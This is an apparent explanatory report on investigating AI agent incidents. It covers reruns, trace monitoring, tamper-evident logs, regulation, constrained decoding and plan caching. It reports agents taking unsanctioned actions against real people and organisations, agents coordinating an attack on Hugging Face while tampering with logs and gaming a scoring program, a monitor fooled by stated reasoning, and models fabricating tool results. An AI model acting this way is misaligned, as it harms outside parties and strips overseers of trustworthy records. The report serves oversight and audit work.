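Rerunning the agent from several saved points can help locate the step that led to the incident. If the refund agent overpays on 1% of runs that start before `get_order` and 30% of runs that start just after a particular result from it, the investigator can focus on that result. Each point needs many runs, so on a long task the investigator has to read the trace first to choose the points. The method can also identify several steps. Mythos 5 could have stopped when it reached the internet, when it chose its plan or at any of the failed attempts that followed.

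Operators may want a language model to read the traces, but stated reasoning can mislead that model too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. On the internal research model's transcript, however, the monitor recognised the harm only where the model had put it into words, and it flagged none of the tool calls or results. A reviewer should therefore examine a trace both with and without the reasoning. Recognising a harmful action is also easier than finding the mistake that led to it, so these figures probably overstate how much a monitor could help an investigator.

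### How likely was it?

The best evidence of how likely an incident was comes from other runs of the same task, which UK AISI had in this case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). AISI counted 10 such runs out of 122 across all the models it tested. AISI could not have known from the worst transcript alone that Mythos 5's conduct recurred across runs.

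Simulations gave much higher rates. In 100 invented scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents produced a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The studies counted different things, and Anthropic's used an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct. Neither rate estimates how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

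Reruns from a saved point show only what the agent does after that point. The refund agent's 6 overpayments in 20 reruns can be used to estimate how often it overpays once it has received the misleading order details. To estimate how often it overpays overall, the shop would also need to know how often the agent receives such details.

For long runs, even a well-measured rate at one point may be of little use in predicting what the agent would have done later. If the internal research model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 68% chance of stopping within the next 200 actions ($1 - 0.945^{20}$). If instead some runs were bound to continue and others to stop, most might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

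### When the evidence is missing

An investigator can replay a run years after the provider has withdrawn the model, but can't rerun it. A newer model is no substitute because it may act differently from the same point. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. On the next turn, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, its successor Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. A company that tested only Opus 5 would have concluded that the incident was very unlikely. An operator that expects to need reruns should do them soon after an incident, or use a model whose weights it can keep.

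Both investigations replaced the real internet with a simulator, and the models sometimes noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In their invented scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Because that statement is true in a simulator, investigators can't easily tell whether the model would make the same excuse in the real world.

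AISI had the models' complete chains of thought. An operator that rents a model may get only a summary of its reasoning, or nothing. The operator can still establish what the agent did and run experiments on its behaviour, but will have fewer clues about what to test.

A complete trace of the refund agent contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, which the shop may have to delete for privacy reasons. The provider may not have a copy either. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the customer's data. A customer with this arrangement has to keep its own traces. Instead of deleting traces, the shop could restrict access to them, as in the AISI investigation, where a few researchers worked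 with the full transcripts while a larger group used redacted ones.

An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs while attempting to trick a scoring program.

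The harness or a separate gateway should therefore write the log, in a place the agent can't reach. A hash chain makes later changes visible. For each entry $e_i$, the software computes a short code

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

where $H$ is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes at all. If someone alters the 480-dollar refund to 80 dollars, that entry's code no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Anyone who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the operator should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. The chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

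**Outsiders' access.** When a company investigates its own agent, outsiders have to rely on the records it chooses to share unless it gives them access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company reconstructed the agents' activity itself and had outside advisers validate key findings. Three researchers from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, also spent six days on its premises. But OpenAI asked them to cover only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so any earlier causes were outside the scope of their review. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks and covers interviews with employees, as well as transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

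## Do regulators require agents to be repeatable?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor current US guidance on bank models requires an agent to give the same result on a second run. For high-risk uses such as lending, the Act requires records, human oversight and testing, but those duties don't apply until December 2027. The US guidance doesn't cover agents. A firm can therefore use a good record to account for most past decisions. An identical rerun would add little to show that the agent decides well, and the firm needs many varied test runs for that.

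### When the EU's rules apply

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists one category of these, which covers uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A second category covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent probably falls into neither category, but a bank's agent that assesses loan applications would fall under Annex III.

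The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponing them took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets start dates of December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that launched its loan agent in early 2027 and later replaced the underlying model would have to work out whether the replacement counts as a significant change.

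### What the Act asks for

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. The appliedAI Institute points out in its guide to record-keeping that the Act doesn't specify what data other systems must record. The bank must therefore decide whether traceability requires logging the model's full input at every round, which a replay would need.

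*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log might show that an employee confirmed a loan refusal but not whether the employee ever saw the application.

The amendment requires the European Commission to publish guidance by September 2, 2027 on monitoring systems after their release, including a template. This guidance may add more detail. The amendment itself mentions agents mainly as a category. Its list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems puts "Agentic AI" under other emerging technologies and sets no separate rules for agents' records.

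The organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, must keep the logs. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the minimum is six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for a loan that runs for years. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a bank that rents its agent could comply and still lack the records it needs to reconstruct a decision.

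Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires that these people be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. An overseer who has seen one run and assumes the agent always acts that way doesn't understand its limits, so a provider arguably has to tell deployers how much the agent's decisions vary. The article doesn't require the provider to remove that variation. Its strictest rule, for biometric identification, normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but doesn't require the system to run again.

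People seriously affected by a decision based on an AI system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 86*. This right covers most Annex III systems. It starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendment did not postpone it. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether someone refused a loan could use the right before December 2027.

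The Act comes closest to asking for repeatability in Article 9, on testing. The article, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires tests to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". This could mean that the same application always gets the same decision, or that the quality of decisions stays steady. The second reading fits the rest of the article better, because the article calls for tests against "probabilistic thresholds", which allow for some failures. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, refers to consistent performance over a system's whole lifecycle and to an appropriate level of accuracy.

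On the second reading, the bank might decide before testing that at most 2% of applications may get a wrong decision. An agent could pass even if it got different applications wrong in each run. The bank could also test repeatability by requiring the same decision in all ten runs for 95% of applications, but Article 9's wording on tests does not oblige it to.

Officials may eventually test agents themselves, for example by running one repeatedly to see how much it varies. The amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, order operators to provide access to their systems, explain them and retain data. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and it excludes certain systems from financial institutions.

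### US banking guidance

From 2011, banks in the United States followed guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) on "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on a wrong or misused model. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version covers traditional statistical models and simpler kinds of AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

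The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The footnote that leaves agents out also tells banks to use their wider risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such systems need. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, repeated this in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. For now, no official US text on model risk tells banks how many times to test an agent or how far the results may differ.

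A bank that applied the guidance's methods to an agent would have to add repeated runs itself. The guidance describes three parts of validation: examining a model's design, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring its performance over time. For a conventional credit model, the second part might mean comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Such a model usually gives the same score for the same data, so there was little reason to run each case more than once. An agent that refused a loan might have granted it on another run, and a comparison based on one run per application won't reveal that.

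### The argument for determinism before accuracy

A month before the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, Khatchadourian argued that regulated firms should make an agent repeatable before they try to make it more accurate. An examiner may pick any past decision and ask the firm to run it again. If the result changes, the examiner can't tell whether the original decision was typical of the system or happened by chance. On this view, an agent that is right 80% of the time but repeats only half its decisions fails the examination.

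Khatchadourian suggests that firms start with a small, repeatable model, train it further to improve its accuracy, and use more variable models only where a person makes the final decision. This is not a recommendation to deploy a repeatable agent that is usually wrong.

Khatchadourian cites the 2011 guidance and the AI Act, among others, as putting consistency on identical inputs ahead of small gains in accuracy, but the legal support for this is weak. The 2011 guidance is no longer in force, and its replacement excludes agents. The AI Act calls for consistency and accuracy together. The study's pass mark, the same decision on at least 95% of serious alerts, appears in neither the Act's provisions on testing nor the new banking guidance. An examiner could still request a rerun, but those texts don't make a matching result the test of compliance.

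Khatchadourian also argues that a firm can't reliably measure the accuracy of an agent that varies. This is wrong for average accuracy. Suppose the bank draws 1,000 past applications at random, runs the agent once on each, and finds that 75% of its decisions are correct. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points. The margin is the same whether the agent would repeat every decision or only half of them, because each application contributes one right or wrong answer in both cases. If future applications resemble the sample, the bank can predict how many the agent will get right. With a variable agent, it can't be sure which ones.

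The study's results also show how little repeatability guarantees. Qwen2.5 7B was the most repeatable of the models that used tools, and a program that ignored every case and always gave one fixed answer would have beaten it on all three tasks:

| Task | Qwen: same decision on every run | Qwen: correct | Best fixed answer: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction alerts | 100% | 38% | 50% (always dismiss) |
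| Proposed trades | 100% | 20% | 50% (always approve) |
| Data errors | 94% | 42% | 60% (always fix automatically) |

Qwen chose "modify" for 82% of the trades. An examiner who picked ten trades at random would see all ten decisions reproduced, but on average eight would be wrong. The fixed-answer program would do even better on this test because it could never give a different result, yet it would dismiss all 15 alerts that should have been escalated.

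Firms can sometimes have both repeatability and accuracy. On the trades, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same decision on every run in 96% of cases and was right in 63%, though it had fewer runs per case than Qwen. Khatchadourian acknowledges that if no reviewer catches the mistake, one the agent repeats every time can do more harm than an occasional one.

### Can a record replace a rerun?

A firm can account for a decision without reproducing it. Banks cannot rerun a loan officer's judgement, so they keep a file of what the officer saw, decided and wrote down. A complete trace serves the same purpose for an agent. It can record the income figure the agent read, the lending rule it retrieved, the decision it reached and the employee who confirmed that decision.

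A strict duty to reproduce decisions would also be hard to meet with models hosted by outside providers. When Khatchadourian ran the tests, Anthropic's service did not accept a random seed, and Google's accepted one but did not guarantee the same output each time.

A record answers only some of the questions an examiner might ask:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent decide, and from what information? | The trace |
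| Who confirmed the decision? | The approval record |
| How often does the agent decide wrongly? | Tests on many cases with known answers |
| Could the same applicant have got a different decision? | Several new runs from the same information |
| Has the agent changed since the bank tested it? | Old and new versions run on the same cases |

The fourth question is the most awkward for a bank that relies on records alone. Suppose it runs the refused application ten more times with the same information, and the agent approves it five times. If the bank names income and credit history as the main elements of the refusal, it correctly describes what the agent considered but doesn't explain why this applicant was refused, because the same information led to approval half the time. Article 86 doesn't address this case. The bank would do better to treat such an application as a close call and give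 it to an employee, which requires it to find the disagreement between runs before it sends the refusal.

Hsu and colleagues propose that financial firms make a limited, falsifiable claim about each agent. Their paper is a draft for comment, not official guidance, although Mike Hsu is a former Acting Comptroller of the OCC. The claim would cover how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. The firm would have to keep enough evidence to reconstruct the test runs. It couldn't issue the claim if the agent missed a minimum safety standard, however well the agent performed on average. A claim that people supervise the agent would fail if the approval logs showed that they accept requests by reflex.

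The proposal also covers banks whose staff build agents too quickly for each one to be examined. BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such a platform, Hsu and colleagues suggest a claim that the software prevents every agent from taking certain actions, such as reaching customer data outside its authorised task. Testers would attack the platform to look for a counterexample, and a single one would disprove the claim. The agents could plan differently on every run without affecting the claim, as long as the software still blocked those actions. The claim would cover only containment, so the bank would still have to test whether its agents' loan decisions were right.

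## Does constraining the model's output make plans more predictable?

Constraints make the form of a plan predictable, but not its content unless they remove choices. A schema can ensure that every tool call is readable and names a real tool, but the agent may still refund a customer on one run and escalate the same complaint on the next. Stricter constraints can block a refund until the agent has checked the policy. In tests, agents under such constraints also completed more tasks properly.

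### How constrained decoding works

As the model generates each token, constrained decoding blocks any choice that would break a given grammar or schema. A grammar is a set of rules for building valid text, and a schema describes the fields a record must have and the type of value in each. The refund agent's schema might require the name of one of its four tools, followed by arguments of the right type, such as a number for the amount.

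The software repeats these steps for every token:

1. A checker reads the text so far and finds the tokens that could come next and still allow a valid ending. After `{"tool": "`, it allows only tokens that begin one of the four tool names.
2. The software masks all the other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero.
3. It renormalises the remaining probabilities by dividing each one by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
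4. It picks a token in the usual way.

If $V$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j}$$

The first step is the hard one because a model's tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar, according to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025). One token may hold half of a tool's name, or the end of the name plus the quotation mark after it. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) still reports speeds close to those of ordinary generation, after some preprocessing for each grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that the method was unavailable for models such as OpenAI's because the provider did not expose token probabilities. Major providers now enforce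 schemas themselves, according to *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that analyse software.

Suppose the refund agent is choosing its next action. The model gives "refund" a probability of 0.5, "escalate" 0.3, and an invalid token, such as the first word of an apology, the other 0.2. Masking removes the invalid token and leaves a total of 0.8, so "refund" rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and "escalate" to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The output will now always have the right format, but the odds of "refund" over "escalate" are still 5 to 3, and two runs would still choose different actions about 47% of the time. At temperature zero, the agent would choose the refund with or without the mask.

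### When masking distorts the choice

In that example, masking gives the same odds as letting the model write freely and retrying until the output is valid. With longer outputs the two can differ greatly, because the checker tests only whether a valid ending is possible, not how likely the model is to write one.

Say the model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. After A, it would write a valid ending with a probability of only 0.01. After B, it always would. Among the valid outputs, the share that start with A should be

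$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8%. But a valid ending does exist after A, so the mask allows it, and 90% of the outputs start with A. The mask then forces the model into an ending that it would hardly ever have chosen.

For the refund agent, A might be a call to `issue_refund` and B a call to `escalate`. After starting the refund call, the model would nearly always write "up to 80 dollars, if a manager agrees" without the mask, but the schema accepts only a number. With masking, the agent pays a fixed sum unconditionally on 90% of runs. The trace shows a well-formed call, with no sign of the missing condition. An operator that runs its own model could catch such cases by recording how much probability the mask removed at each token and reviewing any payment for which it removed, for example, 99%.

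In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to correct the distortion. ASAp, an earlier method, samples repeatedly and steers later samples away from dead ends. Their method, SHIM, trains a small model to estimate how likely a valid ending is after each allowed token, then multiplies the token's probability by that estimate. With perfect estimates, this would give the correct 8% in the example.

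On 14 grammars for short logical formulas, plain masking took an average of 2.97 seconds per output, ASAp took 16.62, and the faster full version of SHIM took 2.52. That version of SHIM came closer than masking to the correct probabilities on 12 of the 14 grammars. On database queries, it improved three of four cases and made the fourth worse, while ASAp once took about 84 minutes to produce a single output. SHIM needs 1,000 sample outputs and up to five minutes of training for each grammar, so it suits a fixed schema better than one that changes during a run. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself while the mask is on.

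These corrections bring the output closer to what the model would have produced, but don't necessarily make it more repeatable. In the example, two runs start the same way 82% of the time with plain masking and 85% with a perfect correction.

### Do schemas make agents less accurate?

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes models worse at their tasks. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes the worse performance with structured output to the decoder rather than the request for a format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute it to earlier comparisons that changed the prompt or output format along with the token mask. When they kept the prompt and format the same on maths problems and word puzzles, open models were at least as accurate with the mask as without it.

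They also give a proof. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. Then

$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so masking can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the schema permits that answer.

This is compatible with the distortion described above, because the proof counts every invalid output as wrong. If the correct output starts with B, the model produces it 10% of the time with or without the mask. The proof doesn't compare masking with discarding invalid outputs and trying again, which would produce the correct output about 92% of the time.

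It also assumes that the model does the same reasoning in both cases. If the model has to reason inside the schema, accuracy can rise or fall. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how a small model may need to write out its intermediate steps, which a rigid schema forces into fields designed for other software. The model can then give a wrong answer in a valid format. Letting the model reason in ordinary text and constraining only the tool call is therefore safer, and also gives an investigator more to read.

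Constraining the output seems to have little effect on the accuracy of larger models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON (a standard format for structured data) more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. In a smaller test with three of the models, having the provider enforce the schema changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

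Enforcement didn't even guarantee valid JSON in that test. Pass rates with enforcement ranged from 81% to 96%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 87% to 81%. One possible cause is that a response reaches its length limit before the record is complete. The harness should therefore check each output even when the provider promises to enforce the schema.

### When a schema blocks the tools

A schema can also stop an agent from calling its tools. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a live system that had to search for information and then report it in a fixed format. They tested six open-weight models on research tasks such as checking whether a company was legitimate. Every model called its tools in every session without the schema, but none did with the schema on.

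The researchers traced the cause to the mask for the report, which never allowed the angle bracket that the Qwen models use to start a tool call. Instructions, further training and a setting that makes tool calls compulsory did not help, because the mask applies after the model computes its probabilities. Some models then made up the missing information, and one filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results". GPT-5.4 mini, the only closed model in the test, kept calling its tools.

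Turning on the schema only after the agent had finished its tool calls solved the problem but required an extra call to the model. A grammar that accepts either a tool call or a final report should also work. If the shop made neither change, its agent could report that the policy allows a refund without having read the policy, and the report would pass every format check. An auditor has to compare such reports with the tool calls in the trace.

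### Enforcing the order of tool calls

The set of allowed outputs can also depend on what the agent has done so far. In *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark for robots doing household tasks, the software rebuilds the grammar before each call to the model so that the agent can name only objects known to exist at that point. The shop could restrict `get_order` to the customer's own orders, or bar the model from writing an amount above the maximum that `check_policy` returned. *Formal-LLM* (2024), an early system for whole plans, worked out the feasible next steps at each point and asked the model to choose among them.

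Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that enforces rules about order while the model is writing. In its notation, the shop's rule would be roughly

`Before(issue_refund(order=a), True, check_policy(order=b), a == b)`

which means that a refund for an order requires an earlier policy check for the same order. As the model writes a tool call, Agent-C uses a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to find out whether the run could still obey the rules if this call were added. If it couldn't, Agent-C goes back, makes the offending tokens less likely and has the model try again, up to a limit.

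On simulated retail customer service, the results were as follows:

| Model | Obeyed the rules: without Agent-C | With it | Obeyed the rules and completed the task: without Agent-C | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |

The scores of 100% follow from the design, because Agent-C never releases a call that breaks a rule as written. The completion rates are more informative, and they rose. In the experiment that Dantas and colleagues describe, by contrast, blocking unsafe actions left few tasks both safe and correct. In 17 retail cases where a dishonest customer wanted something the policy forbids, Agent-C reduced the share in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it from 29% to zero. The checks increased Qwen3 32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

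For closed models, whose providers don't reveal all the token probabilities, Agent-C can only check each call once it is complete and request another if it breaks a rule. Kamath and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B both this way and with Agent-C intervening while the model wrote the call. The model obeyed the rules every time with both methods, but it completed 42% of the retail tasks when Agent-C intervened during writing and 37% when Agent-C checked finished calls. Intervening early therefore gives an auditor no more assurance than a runtime monitor that checks finished calls, though the agent completes more tasks and writes fewer tokens.

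Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, come closer to measuring predictability, because they ran each task five times and counted only the tasks on which all five runs succeeded. Their system can mask the names of tools whose prerequisites the agent hasn't met and make useful next steps more likely. Alternatively, it lets the agent write any call, blocks the bad ones and tells the agent in words what to do first. The table shows the share of 51 banking tasks on which all five runs succeeded:

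| Model | No constraint | Masking | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 43% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 63% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 84% | 90% |

This is good evidence that enforcing a procedure makes success more repeatable. But text feedback beat masking for all four models, and again on healthcare tasks. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the agent what to do next. On other benchmarks, Llama 3.1 sometimes couldn't act on the feedback, and masking helped it more.

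MENTOR masks each argument separately, so masking alone can't prevent forbidden combinations of individually acceptable values, and MENTOR must also check the finished call. It uses a language model to interpret tool results written in prose, which brings back some of the variability the constraints were meant to remove.

### Do schemas alone reduce variation?

Little direct evidence shows that a schema by itself makes an agent's decisions more repeatable. Khatchadourian recommends "schema-first" agents, which give every decision in a fixed format. In a pilot with ten transaction alerts, gpt-oss-20b matched its reference decision on 40% of runs with this design and on 5% without it. Khatchadourian also reports how schema-first agents would perform under redeployment, faulty data and market shocks, but measured only the baselines. The other figures are projections, made by subtracting a typical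 loss from each baseline, so they are not evidence that the design holds up under stress.

Even the measured comparison is doubtful. By the study's definition, the reference run always matches itself, so an agent with 8 to 16 runs per case can't score below about 6%. The pilot's 5% must come from a different calculation. The later, much larger experiment didn't compare the two designs.

Constraining the output may have only a limited effect. An agent that must answer "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate" can still choose a different option on each run. Arguments vary more than the choice of tools, and Yagubyan suggests that training teaches models more clearly which tools to call than which values to pass. A schema usually fixes only an argument's type, so one that asks for a number would accept both 80 and 95 dollars.

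Operators can reduce the variation further by giving the model less to decide. *Less Is More* describes a design in which the model fills in a short JSON record and ordinary code turns it into a database query. The shop's model could record only which item the customer is claiming for and why, and leave the shop's software to look up the price and apply the policy. Runs A and B would then pay the same sum whenever they produced the same record. The model could still misread the complaint, but an auditor would find the mistake in one of two fields.

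### What constraints give an auditor

A plan in a fixed schema is easier to check because a program can read it directly. Since the plans share the same fields, the shop could also compare the decisions and amounts across a thousand runs to see how often they differ.

With a closed list of tools, the auditor knows in advance what kinds of action the agent can take. How much this helps depends on the tools. Limiting the refund agent to its four tools rules out a great deal, but adding a command line to the list would let it do almost anything.

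The trace should include the grammar or schema applied at each step. Without it, an investigator who sees that the agent escalated a complaint can't tell whether the constraint allowed any other action.

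## Does reusing stored plans make agents easier to audit?

A stored plan is easier to audit than a fresh one if a person has reviewed it and software controls how the agent applies it. The best-known plan cache meets neither condition, because its designers built it to save money. Turning a plan into fixed workflow code helps an auditor more than caching it, since software then controls the order of the steps on every run. With either method, a mistake in the stored plan can affect every case that uses it.

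### How Agentic Plan Caching works

A cache is a store of earlier results for software to reuse. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, store plan templates, which are plans without names, numbers or other details specific to one task. In their system, one model plans and a second, the actor, reads the documents and carries out the plan. A request goes through these steps:

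1. A small model reads the request and writes a keyword for its general purpose, such as "working capital ratio".
2. The software looks for exactly the same keyword in the cache.
3. If the keyword is there (a hit), a small, cheap model adapts the stored template to the new request, writing one message to the actor at a time.
4. If it isn't (a miss), a large, expensive model plans from scratch.
5. After a miss, a filter cuts the log of the run down to its essentials and a small model removes the names and numbers. The software stores the result as a new template.

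In one example, the agent had to find Costco's working capital ratio for 2019. The large model queried the actor for the company's current assets and current liabilities, then divided one by the other. The template kept these steps but left out the company, year and figures. For a later question about Best Buy's ratio for 2021, the small model followed the template and answered 1.19.

Zhang and colleagues write that templates come from runs with correct outputs, but their published algorithm stores a template after every cache miss that ends in an answer. In live use, an operator often doesn't yet know whether that answer is correct.

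Caching cut costs by an average of 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of the best baseline, which always used the large planner. It also cut latency by 27.28% in a test on 100 financial questions. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27 and accuracy from 37.58% to 36.97%. GAIA tasks rarely repeat, so the agent seldom found a template for its first plan. Most reuse came later, when it revised a plan.

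Accuracy fell more on the financial questions than it did on average, from 91% to 85.5%. A cache with room for only one template matched 2% of requests and scored 92%, while one with room for 100 matched 46% and scored 85.5%. Accepting similar keywords as well as identical ones raised the share of matched requests to as much as 64%, but accuracy fell to 77%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation focuses mainly on cost. They didn't measure whether the cache made plans more consistent or easier to check. Their prompt for adapting a template has the small model write "N/A" where its reasoning would go, which would make an investigation harder.

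### Other ways to reuse a plan

*A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) describes AgentReuse, which relies less on the model. The system is designed for personal assistants on phones and similar devices. When a user asks, "Book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow", a classifier identifies the request as a booking and picks out the date and the two cities. The software removes these details and compares the remaining words with earlier booking requests. If it finds a close match, it runs the stored plan with the new date and cities. The plan lists each step's tool and inputs, so no model has to rewrite it.

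AgentReuse gave the same response as planning from scratch in 93 of 100 tests, a result that measures agreement rather than accuracy. Li and colleagues also report that it cut latency by 93.12%, but they count only planning time and assume that every new plan takes 31.8 seconds. In their test, 93% of requests correctly matched a stored plan, although they estimate that only about 30% of real requests are identical or similar.

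*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) stores which step usually follows another. In one simulation, after being sent to grasp an object, a robot next put it into a container 59.7% of the time. The agent takes the most likely next step from the cache while a language model checks the choice in the background and corrects the cache. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the success rate rose by 22 percentage points on average, latency fell by 65%, and token use fell by 50%.

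Those gains depend on a cache that keeps changing. On a transport task, a version with a fixed cache succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the full system. Approving the cache once isn't enough for an audit, because it changes while the agent works. But each agent's cache takes up at most about one kilobyte, so an operator could save a copy with every decision without using much storage.

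### Turning a plan into code

An operator can also have a model write a program once and then run that program on every later request. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave a model traces of successful runs on three recurring tasks in simulated phone apps, such as moving one alarm and disabling the rest. The model wrote a workflow for each task, mostly in ordinary code. Where a workflow needed a model's judgement, the model could only choose from a list of options, and software determined what happened after each choice.

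The workflows succeeded on all 30 new cases, and the original agent succeeded on 29. A typical workflow run cost 1/98 as much as an agent run, and the savings covered the cost of creating each workflow after 31 to 50 runs. The new cases repeated instructions from the traces with different data, so the test doesn't show how the workflows would handle unfamiliar requests.

An auditor can read such a workflow before it runs, see every route through it and count the points where a model makes a choice. The three workflows had zero, one and two such points. But the model can write different workflows from the same traces. For one task, it wrote workflows of 20, 15 and 19 steps, all of which solved every test case. An approval therefore covers only one version, and the operator has to repeat the review for each new one.

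*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability on 400 tasks that required calling the right function. The generated code gave the same output every time, while a model that handled each request afresh at temperature zero did so 95% of the time. The code was wrong on 16 tasks, and a check against known answers caught all 16 before deployment. An organization would need known answers for its own cases to run the same check.

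Code alone handles messy input poorly. On scanned invoices, pattern-matching code got 20.3% of the key fields right, compared with 80.0% when the code called a model to read them. The shop would still need a model to interpret a customer's claim, and the model's interpretation could vary.

Results can still vary a lot when models work within a fixed workflow. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split written procedures into steps that receive only the information they need, with software controlling the order. They tested this on 25 patient-referral cases, running each ten times. All ten runs were correct in about 72% of cases, compared with 16% when the agent worked from the written procedure, but at least one run was wrong in the rest.

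### A template for refunds

Suppose the shop stores this template under the keyword "refund for damaged item":

1. Fetch the order.
2. Check the refund policy for the damaged item.
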